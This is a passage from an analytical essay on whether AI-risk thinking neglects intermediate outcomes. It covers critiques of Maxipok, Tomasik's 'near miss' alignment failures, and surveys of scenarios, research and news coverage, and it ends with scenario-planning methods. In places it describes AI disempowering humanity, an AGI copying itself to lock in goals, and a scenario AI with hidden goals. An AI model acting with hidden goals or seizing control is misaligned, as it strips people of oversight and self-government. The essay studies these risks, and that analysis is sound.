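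This reply shows that luck would average out across the groups, but people could still change the odds. All the groups would descend from one civilisation and might inherit similar laws, AI systems and moral ideas. If an early reform raised every group's chance of using its resources well from 50 to 55 per cent, the expected share of groups that did so would rise by 5 percentage points, however many groups there were.

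MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should combine a forecast that has two peaks with forecasts that don't, and that the combination will usually put some probability in the middle. In the world-government case, if there is a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would eventually converge on a near-best form anyway, erasing the 5 per cent loss, the expected loss is 0.025. That is still more than the 0.01 gained by preventing extinction. A planner would have to be more than 80 per cent confident of convergence for the world government to be worthwhile.

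This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. But perhaps far more is at stake if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, and planners should act as if this is true even if it probably isn't. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A 10 per cent chance that the best uses are 1,000 times better than typical ones contributes 100 to the expected ratio. A 1 per cent chance that they are 100,000 times better contributes 1,000, and a 0.01 per cent chance that they are ten billion times better contributes a million. The most extreme hypothesis therefore always dominates the calculation, as in a Pascalian wager.

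### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The argument so far treats Maxipok as a general claim about which actions are best. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replies to a shorter version of the argument that MacAskill and Assadi posted online. He objects that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb. The proper test is how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might follow, and one awkward case about a world government isn't enough to make it fail.

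MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on a broader class of "grand challenges" as well. Cotton-Barratt says they don't directly argue that pursuing these would do more good than following Maxipok. Another commenter adds that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

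Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible than the strong one. It holds that most of the ways humanity could become locked into something worse than the best outcomes would leave less than 10 per cent of the value otherwise possible. Such losses would count as existential catastrophes, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The weaker form allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

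How far this rescues Maxipok depends on the proportions of drastic and mild lock-ins, which nobody knows. Suppose that 80 per cent of harmful lock-ins are drastic and leave 5 per cent of the value, while the other 20 per cent are mild and leave 80 per cent. The drastic ones contribute 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, to the average loss, and the mild ones 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The drastic ones therefore account for 95 per cent of the loss, and Maxipok is an excellent guide. If the proportions were reversed, the drastic ones would contribute 0.19 and the mild ones 0.16, so nearly half the loss would come from mild lock-ins, which Maxipok leaves out.

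Part of this dispute is verbal. Greaves observes that writers define existential catastrophe differently. Someone who counts losing half of humanity's potential as "drastic" can classify many intermediate outcomes as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would cover them without any change to the rule. But they would then be treating a half-successful future and human extinction as the same kind of failure, with no way to choose between them.

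### Do smaller changes last?

Another possible argument for Maxipok is that the effects of anything less than a catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only extinction has permanent effects, people should instead maximise the chance that *some* civilisation of human origin survives. AI that replaced humanity would count as one, so this rule would give little reason to work on alignment. In a separate comment, MacAskill says that among futures where AI disempowers humans, humans survive in most and the AI spreads to other stars in essentially all. He concludes that AI safety is about who guides the long-term future rather than whether there is one.

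MacAskill and Assadi also describe how smaller changes could become permanent. An AGI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't drifted. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because of the distances between them, so the first division of space might last indefinitely. Temporary power could also become permanent in stages. A dictator who is secure for 10 years might use that time to gain another 20, and AGI might arrive before those years are over.

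In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions are far more likely to fade over time than those of attempts to prevent extinction. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He put the chance of reaching a point of no return for intelligent life from Earth at roughly 1 to 5 per cent. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much.

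One objection to the idea that AI rule could be permanent is that the ruler would keep learning. New evidence could change how it pursued its goals, and new experience could shift the meaning of the concepts people had used to express those goals. An AI that enforced "democracy" for a million years might end up protecting something its designers wouldn't recognise. This gives us reason to doubt that people can lock in a *particular* future, but it is a weaker reason to expect the effects of early choices to disappear.

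### When nearly right is worse than wrong

Some futures could be much worse than nothing, though the discussion so far has mostly compared good futures with worthless ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people often ask whether humanity will go extinct or build a utopia, and forget that a surviving civilisation could spread suffering through space. AI could cause such suffering even by doing what people want. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warn that aligning AI with society's current, flawed values could amplify and lock in its moral blind spots.

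Another possibility is what Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls a "near miss", an attempt to align AI that falls just short of success. An AI that has learned nearly all human values might fill the universe with minds like ours but get something essential wrong, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to create minds for their own sake.

In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of what people value, but an error reverses its sign. The AI then creates the worst world it can, and the more accurately people have described their values, the worse that world is. Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, and engineers could guard against it with redundant checks. But people do make mistakes of this kind, and one in 2016 did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have. A member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant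 to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and told a colleague that the campaign chairman should change his password immediately.

In a second, slightly more plausible example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands what happiness requires and fills space with minds that have severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than a victim of an AI that was trying to cause suffering, but there could be astronomically many of them.

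If near misses are a serious danger, alignment research could increase this risk before reducing it. The risk would be close to zero with no alignment research, because AI would be nowhere near human values, and zero with perfect alignment. It peaks somewhere in between, and Tomasik doesn't know which side of the peak the world is on now.

He also doubts that near misses are worse than clean failures overall. An AI with most of human values might at least avoid the most extreme agony, while an AI that cared only about paperclips might run simulations full of it because they were useful. An AI that misunderstood consciousness might also create fewer conscious minds, and so less suffering, than a fully aligned one. These are good reasons not to assume that every near miss is a disaster, but a few cases like the reversed sign could still account for most of the expected suffering.

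If near misses are worse than clean failures, Maxipok can also overlook valuable improvements. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment has a 60 per cent chance of full success, worth 100, a 30 per cent chance of clean failure, worth 0, and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, worth −200. The expected value is 60 − 20, or 40. Assuming that partial success has middling value, and scoring the near miss at 50, would give 65 instead. If researchers could turn every near miss into a clean failure, the expected value would rise by 20 points, the same gain as raising the chance of full success from 60 to 80 per cent and cutting the chance of clean failure from 30 to 10. But this would not count as an improvement under Maxipok, because near misses and clean failures are both existential catastrophes and the probability of an OK outcome would still be 60 per cent.

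## How much attention intermediate outcomes receive

One can partly test the claim that intermediate outcomes get too little attention by counting, but the results depend on whose attention one counts. Newspapers and courts deal mostly with partial harms, while AI companies' safety rules mostly concern catastrophes. Nearly all the evidence is about current AI, and there is no good count of how much attention goes to the intermediate outcomes that much stronger AI might bring.

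### Published scenarios

The table below compares published sets of scenarios. A scenario counts as intermediate if, when it ends, AI has had large effects, humanity has neither died out nor permanently lost control, and the world is still far from the best it could be. If a scenario has several endings, each counts separately.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls *AI 2027* the most detailed public version of the argument for AGI within a few years. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a small committee controls an aligned superintelligence, and people become very rich and start to settle space.

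*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, varies whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. In its Big AI scenario, a few companies sell AI agents that make businesses much more productive. It ends either with workers losing out or with companies too powerful for governments to challenge.

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 people. The workshop's aim was to find policies to reduce existential risk, but at least one of its four scenarios for 2030 describes an intermediate outcome. In Pause Perdures, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the resulting outrage leads to a treaty that bans very large training runs.

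The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, describes two hopeful futures in *AI Pathways*. One relies on powerful AI tools that rarely act by themselves, and the other on decentralised groups that focus on defensive technologies.

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines different rates of AI progress with different levels of preparation among workers.

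| Set | Publisher | Date | Number of scenarios | How many are intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Five Worlds of AI* | Aaronson and Barak | 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Pathways workshop | Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute | 2023 | 4 | At least 1 |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | 2025 | 1, with 2 endings | 0 |
| *The future of AI* | Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 5, with 10 endings | At least 4 endings |
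| *AI Pathways* | Foresight Institute | 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| *Four Futures for Jobs* | World Economic Forum | 2026 | 4 | Up to 4 |
| *Exploring possible AI trajectories* | OECD | 2026 | 4 | The rule doesn't apply |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | 2026 | 5 | At least 2 |

Intermediate outcomes appear in almost every set of scenarios to which the rule can be applied, including those written for officials and businesses. *AI 2027* is the exception. Scenario writers therefore don't generally leave these outcomes out.

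However, the rule probably overstates how common intermediate outcomes are. Most of these stories stop around 2030, and some end in a muddle only because they stop there. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off, for example, the leading AI has hidden goals in 2030 but hasn't yet acted on them in a way that settles the outcome. The rule would also count the comfortable 2035 of *A Medium Scenario* as intermediate, although Bostrom's definition would not.

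Some classifications are also debatable. A reader who thinks rule by a small committee is a serious flaw could call the happier ending of *AI 2027* intermediate. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, AI stocks crash and people come to see AI as just another tool, so AI's effects may be too small for the ending to qualify.

The rule also doesn't work for the OECD's set, which describes how capable AI becomes rather than how well things turn out. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a similar difficulty. Its five scenarios range from a modest economic boost to growth of 30 per cent a year or more, and include human extinction. Extinction is clearly extreme, but growth rates alone don't show whether the other four futures would be good.

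The table's biggest weakness is that it gives every scenario equal weight. *AI 2027* probably had far more readers than most of the others, and one vivid story can influence a debate more than ten cautious ones. No good count exists of how many people have read each set or how often policymakers use them. The table also isn't a random sample of published scenarios.

The Foresight Institute says it chose its two futures because people often mention them but rarely explore them in detail. It says discussion tends to concentrate on a few well-known paths that involve AGI, short timelines or centralised control. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred the future with AI tools, at least in the near term. In a discussion below the announcement, one of the organisers explained that people mostly saw this future as a temporary solution that would let humanity build AGI later, when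 it was better prepared.

### Research and funding

Research on AI safety has grown quickly, but little of it directly concerns catastrophes. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, while the share on ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

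Silva defined safety research as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so this looks like a shift towards extreme outcomes. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

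The figure of 28 is a poor measure of how many researchers are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Someone may study the inside of a model to detect a deceptive superintelligence or to fix a chatbot's mistakes, and the paper's title and abstract may not show which. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, had this problem with 55,794 papers from three conferences. It found 101 papers on the same four topics among 2,328 safety papers, or 4.3 per cent. The researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were bad at this and that even people's judgements could be contradictory.

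Intermediate outcomes are harder still to find in these counts, because the categories don't record how capable the AI is. Silva's safety category includes 21 papers on policy and governance and 6 on strategy and forecasting, and the ethics category includes 58 on labour and data work and 187 on misinformation and public debate. A paper about a country where AI does most of the work could belong in several of these groups, but a paper about how today's companies treat the people who label their data would also count as labour research.

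Work on intermediate outcomes might also fall between two research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers form largely separate networks, and that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), only the safety literature uses the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, while current and near-term effects on labour and the environment feature much more in the ethics literature. A study of mass unemployment caused by near-superhuman AI would need both the safety researchers' assumptions about capability and the ethics researchers' knowledge of social harm. The division makes such work harder to organise, but it doesn't show how much of it exists.

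There is much less evidence on funding. The Effective Altruism Forum analysis searched papers for links to organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was acknowledged in 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the next most common charitable funder. But in 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers the researchers could retrieve had a link to any of these organisations or funders, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Most of the growth in safety papers therefore seems to come from outside the community that has historically worried most about extinction.

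There is no good breakdown of funding across extreme outcomes, intermediate outcomes and present harms. A paper's acknowledgements don't show how much funding it received, and much safety work appears in reports and blog posts rather than at conferences.

### News coverage

Existential risk is a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published in English between January 2022 and October 2024. About half reported societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third reported legal problems such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Only 7.2 per cent reported existential risks. The share was 9.1 per cent in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones.

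These figures make it hard to argue that newspapers ignore partial harms in favour of doomsday. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) similarly found that three leading American newspapers emphasise AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

But the global study also shows how a count can miss intermediate outcomes. Its human coders identified a category called "Structure/Power", whose name suggests the kind of change that would matter most in an intermediate future. The language model that sorted the full set of articles was bad at recognising this category, so Allaham and colleagues left it out of the results. A quarter of the articles mentioned economic risks, but the study doesn't separate stories about workers who lose their jobs to current chatbots from predictions of an economy with hardly any human workers.

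A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), is slightly more informative. It covered six countries and used different categories, one of which combines overreliance on AI with the loss of human agency. This category received the least coverage, appearing in 9.3 per cent of articles, which is one of the few pieces of evidence that journalists pay little attention to something resembling gradual disempowerment. But the category also includes doctors who accept an AI's diagnosis without enough scrutiny, which can happen with today's AI.

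*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews from before the current AI boom, in which experts complained that popular culture had polarised views of AI. One said that the wonderful stories about AGI in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the subject easy to discuss, but don't mean that the greatest risk lies there. These experts could be right about films and books even though most newspaper articles are about more ordinary problems.

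### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with three online survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

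Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

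On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

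The second experiment gave one hint of distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a change that was not statistically significant. Across all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

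A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from this that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments do make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines stop people caring about bias or job losses. But a survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, whereas parliaments and foundations have limited time and money to divide among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes herself was careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

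The experiments have other limits. They measured responses to one set of headlines, not to years of coverage, and the participants came from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender. They also compared existential risks only with immediate ones, so they don't show whether reading about extinction makes people more or less interested in questions such as how a country should share the wealth that AGI creates.

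People who want the public to care about AI have reason to talk about partial harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If campaigners focus on those topics, public attention could move further towards present harms even while experts become more worried about extinction.

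### Whose attention?

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened to someone. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These accusations are grave, but they concern partial harms from existing products. Someone who looked only at court records would conclude that extreme outcomes were the neglected ones.

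Officials have historically given much attention to present harms too. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 sets of AI guidelines, about a quarter of them from governments. Some 47 per cent addressed only short-term problems, about 2 per cent only long-term problems, and 52 per cent both. This last group comes closest to measuring attention to intermediate outcomes, because it includes concerns such as labour displacement and interference in democracy. But it also includes existential risk, and nearly two thirds of the 200 sets date from 2017 to 2019, before modern chatbots.

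Silva cites recent measures in California and New York as part of a policy shift from harms to the public towards catastrophic risk.

The strongest evidence of a bias towards extremes comes from AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would require extra precautions. Silva notes that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no equivalent trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use. A gradual loss of human influence would be hard to fit into such a framework, because there may be no single capability that marks the point where it becomes dangerous.

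The evidence on how much attention writers on long-term strategy give to intermediate outcomes is mostly anecdotal. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the expectation of superintelligence dominates discussion, and the Foresight Institute has a similar impression. But the growing literature on gradual disempowerment shows that strategists don't ignore intermediate outcomes completely. Conference papers can't settle the matter, because much of the writing on strategy appears on forums, in think tank reports and in online essays. Nobody seems to have counted how much of it is about intermediate outcomes, so the claim of neglect has the least support in long-term strategy, where people make it most often.

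### Present harms and future muddles

Much of the evidence above concerns present harms, which are easy to confuse with intermediate outcomes. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in 2026 does partial harm, but it isn't an example of a middling future with much stronger AI. In such a future, most people might have excellent medical care but no paid work, and a few companies might make the important decisions.

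Work on present harms can help with that future. A court ruling on who is responsible when a chatbot injures someone may set a precedent for later systems, and regulators who learn to inspect today's models will be better prepared for stronger ones. But a lawsuit about a chatbot won't settle how a government should raise money when few people earn wages, or how citizens could remove an AI from a job it does better than any official. These questions may get very little attention even if newspapers often report AI's failings.

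Suppose, with invented figures, that of 100 articles about AI's harms, 90 are about current systems, 7 are about extinction and 3 are about partial harms from much stronger AI. Intermediate outcomes get 93 per cent of the attention if they include everything short of extinction, 30 per cent if we count only the ten articles about much stronger AI, and 3 per cent if we count partial harms from such AI as a share of all 100 articles.

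A useful count would therefore record how capable each article or report assumes AI will be and how good or bad the resulting world is. This seems feasible, at least for news. In the 27-country study, two people independently sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm and agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability score of 0.97 out of 1, though the language model then performed poorly on some of their categories. Strategy essays would be harder to sort because they often leave the final outcome vague, but even a few hundred would be better evidence than the impressions people now rely on.

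## How scenarios are built and whether the methods favour extremes

Published AI scenarios include plenty of intermediate outcomes, but the methods used to build them could still draw attention to the extremes. The standard method favours extremes in one respect, because it builds scenarios from opposite values of two uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves, and usually leaves out the values in between. But specialists also criticise it for producing too few extreme outcomes. Both criticisms can be right, because the uncertainties are causes, and a moderate cause can have an extreme result.

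### Kahn's postwar states

Scenario planning owes much to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s at RAND, which the US Air Force then funded. By the end of that decade many people believed that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. Kahn disagreed. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, assessed the damage such a war would do, including genetic harm and the time a country would need to recover. His book *On Thermonuclear War*, from the same year, contains a table headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States":

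| Dead | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The table was an early argument that planners were ignoring everything between peace and annihilation. If shelters and better strategy could turn a war that killed 80 million people into one that killed 20 million, they would save 60 million lives and, on Kahn's figures, shorten recovery by 40 years. Someone who thinks every nuclear war ends in annihilation has no reason to prefer one row of the table to another. The Hoover Institution summarises the book's message as "disasters come in very different sizes". According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn thought the public could hardly distinguish 2 million deaths from 100 million in the early 1950s, but could by the end of the decade.

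Kahn also tried to explain why people preferred to think in extremes. He called the belief in mutual annihilation "comforting" because it let people hope that the horror of war would prevent it. The belief also saved money, since people who expected shelters to fail had no reason to pay for them.

The recovery times are the weakest part of the table, because nobody had ever seen a country recover from such a war. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), a review of a biography of Kahn, reports the biographer's view that it was folly to play down the scientific uncertainties, but the reviewer replies that Kahn admitted them constantly. Either way, the argument for distinguishing the rows depends only on the column of deaths. A more troubling objection is that describing a survivable war might make leaders more willing to fight one. The same objection could apply to people who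 describe tolerable futures with badly controlled AI.

Kahn wanted people to study the middling states so that they could do something about them. He wasn't recommending a muddle, and wrote that technology was advancing so fast that it was hard to believe muddling through would work.

### Building a matrix for AI

Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at Royal Dutch Shell, where he worked on them from 1971 to 1982. His purpose differed from Kahn's. He wanted scenarios to make managers "question their own model of reality" (quoted in Crawford, *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*). Stories that differ sharply from one another, and from what managers expect, suit that purpose well.

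This work led to intuitive logics, a method in which a group picks key uncertainties and writes a few contrasting stories. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the standard method. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) reports that published versions have anywhere from five to fifteen or more steps, but they share a common core.

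Suppose a government wants to prepare for AI by 2040. It brings together officials and, ideally, some outsiders with unusual views. They list the driving forces, meaning large political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal changes that the government can't control. Some, such as an ageing population, are nearly certain and belong in every scenario. The group ranks the rest by how uncertain they are and how much they matter, then chooses two that rank highly on both and don't simply determine each other.

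If the group chooses the speed of capability growth and the distribution of power over the strongest systems, and gives each two contrasting values, it gets four worlds:

| | Concentrated power | Divided power |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | One developer or state pulls far ahead, and everyone else depends on its decisions | Several rivals build very strong AI at about the same time and race one another |
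| Slow growth | A few firms rent out useful AI and collect most of the profit | Many suppliers sell similar tools, which spread gradually through the economy |

Members of the group then write a chain of causes and effects leading from the present to each world in 2040. In the basic version, the government doesn't act in these stories, because they describe conditions the government would have to cope with. Finally, the group tests its plans against each world, sometimes using just ticks and crosses, and lists early signs that would suggest one of the worlds is arriving.

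None of the four worlds has to be an extreme outcome. Slow growth with divided power could produce a comfortable muddle. Fast growth with concentrated power could produce anything from a near-best future to an existential catastrophe, depending on whether the AI obeys its owners and what they want. If the group had used alignment as one of its axes, its stories would probably have divided more neatly into good futures and terrible ones. The choice of axes therefore strongly affects whether intermediate outcomes appear, and a group can miss this effect when choosing them.

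### What the corners leave out

Now suppose, with invented figures, that each axis has three levels instead of two, that the chances of low, medium and high are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, and that the axes are independent. The probability of each combination is then the product of two of these figures:

| | Concentrated (25%) | Partly shared (50%) | Divided (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (25%) | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
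| Medium (50%) | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Slow (25%) | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The four corners have a combined probability of 25 per cent, the same as the centre cell alone. A group that writes scenarios only for the corners therefore leaves out three quarters of the probability. If a third axis with the same chances were added, the eight corners would account for only 12.5 per cent.

The result changes if the axes are linked. Suppose fast growth always concentrated power, medium growth always left it partly shared, and slow growth always divided it. Two of the corners would then have a combined probability of 50 per cent, and the other two would be impossible. The group would still have left out the outcomes that make up the other 50 per cent, and would have spent half its effort on impossible scenarios.

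The matrix covers every possibility if each axis is split at the median, so that "fast" means anything above it and "slow" anything below it. But each quadrant's story has to describe a particular outcome. A writer asked for a world of fast growth is unlikely to describe one where growth is only slightly faster than the median, because four stories written that way would be nearly identical.

Leaving out the middle can change which plan a government prefers. A government might compare a contingency plan that takes effect only when a clear signal appears, such as one company gaining an overwhelming lead, with a steadier plan that builds up public services and expertise whatever happens. The contingency plan scores 7 in every corner but only 3 elsewhere, because no clear signal ever comes. The steady plan scores 6 everywhere. If the government tests the plans against only the four corners,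 the contingency plan scores higher. With the probabilities in the grid, however, the contingency plan's expected score is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 3 = 4, well below the steady plan's 6.

Wright and colleagues, who specialise in scenario methods, argue that the most important scenarios for an organisation are often those in which it achieves its aims extremely well or fails at them completely, and that basic intuitive logics may not produce them. A group that starts from causes can easily write four moderately different worlds in which nothing disastrous happens. Their remedy is the backwards logic method, in which the group starts from the organisation's objectives, describes extreme success or failure, and works back to what could cause it. If a government's objective is that citizens can remove their rulers, the group would ask how citizens might permanently lose that power.

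A group could also work backwards from an intermediate outcome. It could ask what might cause citizens to keep their votes but lose half of their influence over what the state does. Working backwards would also show that several paths can lead to the same result. Power over AI might become concentrated because one company makes a sudden breakthrough, because a few firms slowly buy up their competitors, or because a government takes over the industry. An official who has read only the story about a breakthrough may be watching for the wrong signs.

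### Trends, preferences, rivals and simulations

Trend-based methods start from a middle outcome. In trend-impact analysis, an analyst projects an existing trend, lists events that could change it, and gives each event a probability and an effect. Suppose the trend implies that AI will do 60 per cent of office work by 2035. A treaty limiting AI has a 20 per cent chance and would lower that share by 20 percentage points, while a research breakthrough has an independent 30 per cent chance and would raise it by 30. AI's share then has a 56 per cent chance of being 60 per cent (neither event), a 14 per cent chance of being 40 per cent (treaty only), a 24 per cent chance of being 90 per cent (breakthrough only), and a 6 per cent chance of being 70 per cent (both). The related technique of cross-impact analysis lets one event change the probability of another, so the breakthrough might make the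 treaty more likely.

These methods can't easily leave out a probable middle, because they report how probable each result is. But they depend on past trends and on the events that someone thought to list, so they would handle a steady increase in automation much better than an unprecedented kind of AI. An analyst who based the main scenario on the trend could overlook an extreme outcome as easily as an analyst using a matrix can overlook an intermediate one.

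The French school, La Prospective, which Gaston Berger founded and Michel Godet expanded, starts from the future people want. Wright and colleagues say it often develops a single scenario of an ideal future, and Crawford calls it preference-based. The hopeful futures in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* take a somewhat similar approach. A preferred future need not be close to perfect. For example, a country might aim for one in which AI does most of the work and citizens still control the state. But describing a preferred future doesn't estimate how likely it is, and it can make every other future seem to result from a lack of will.

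In role-play, people act as governments, companies or other rivals and respond to one another's moves. RAND was a pioneer of such games. They give an account of how powerful people will behave as a story unfolds, which basic intuitive logics lacks. This matters for muddled outcomes because one of the main reasons to expect them is that institutions and rivals push back. Someone writing alone can let a company seize control in a paragraph, but in a game, a player in the role of the army or a competitor can object. Wright and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong in which playing a role led to consistently better decisions than just thinking about it. Still, players can only use the powers that the game's designers give them, so a game in which the AI can do nothing by itself will never end in an AI takeover.

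Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), starts with a plan and builds scenarios afterwards. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and record where it fails. They look for the conditions that the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario. They then revise the plan and run it again.

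Suppose a government plans to keep funding public services mainly by taxing wages. Analysts simulate 10,000 futures, and the plan fails in 2,400 of them. In most of the failures, workers' share of national income falls below 45 per cent and most of the profits from AI go abroad. Both could happen with medium growth and partly shared power, in the centre of the grid that the corner stories leave out. The simulated futures needn't be equally likely, so the plan doesn't necessarily have a 24 per cent chance of failing. But the government can now ask whether those two conditions are likely enough to justify a better tax system. If that system costs 2 units and prevents a loss of 40, it is worth having whenever the chance of those conditions exceeds 5 per cent.

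Robust decision making doesn't inherently favour extreme or intermediate scenarios, because it searches for whatever conditions make plans fail. It can miss failures that depend on a mechanism nobody included in the model, or that fall outside the analysts' definition of failure. If analysts count only the collapse of the state as a failure, they will find only extreme scenarios.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

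Adding an event to a story cannot make it more probable, since everything else in the story still has to happen. People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

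Wright and colleagues warn that writing a scenario can have the same effect on its writers. If an AI scenario has ten main steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, although no single step looks doubtful. This applies to *A Medium Scenario* as much as to *AI 2027*. The conjunction fallacy favours detailed stories, so it favours extreme outcomes only if people describe those in more detail.

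A related bias gives the extremes a more direct advantage. People tend to think an event is more likely when someone "unpacks" it by listing particular ways it could happen. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58 per cent. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73 per cent.

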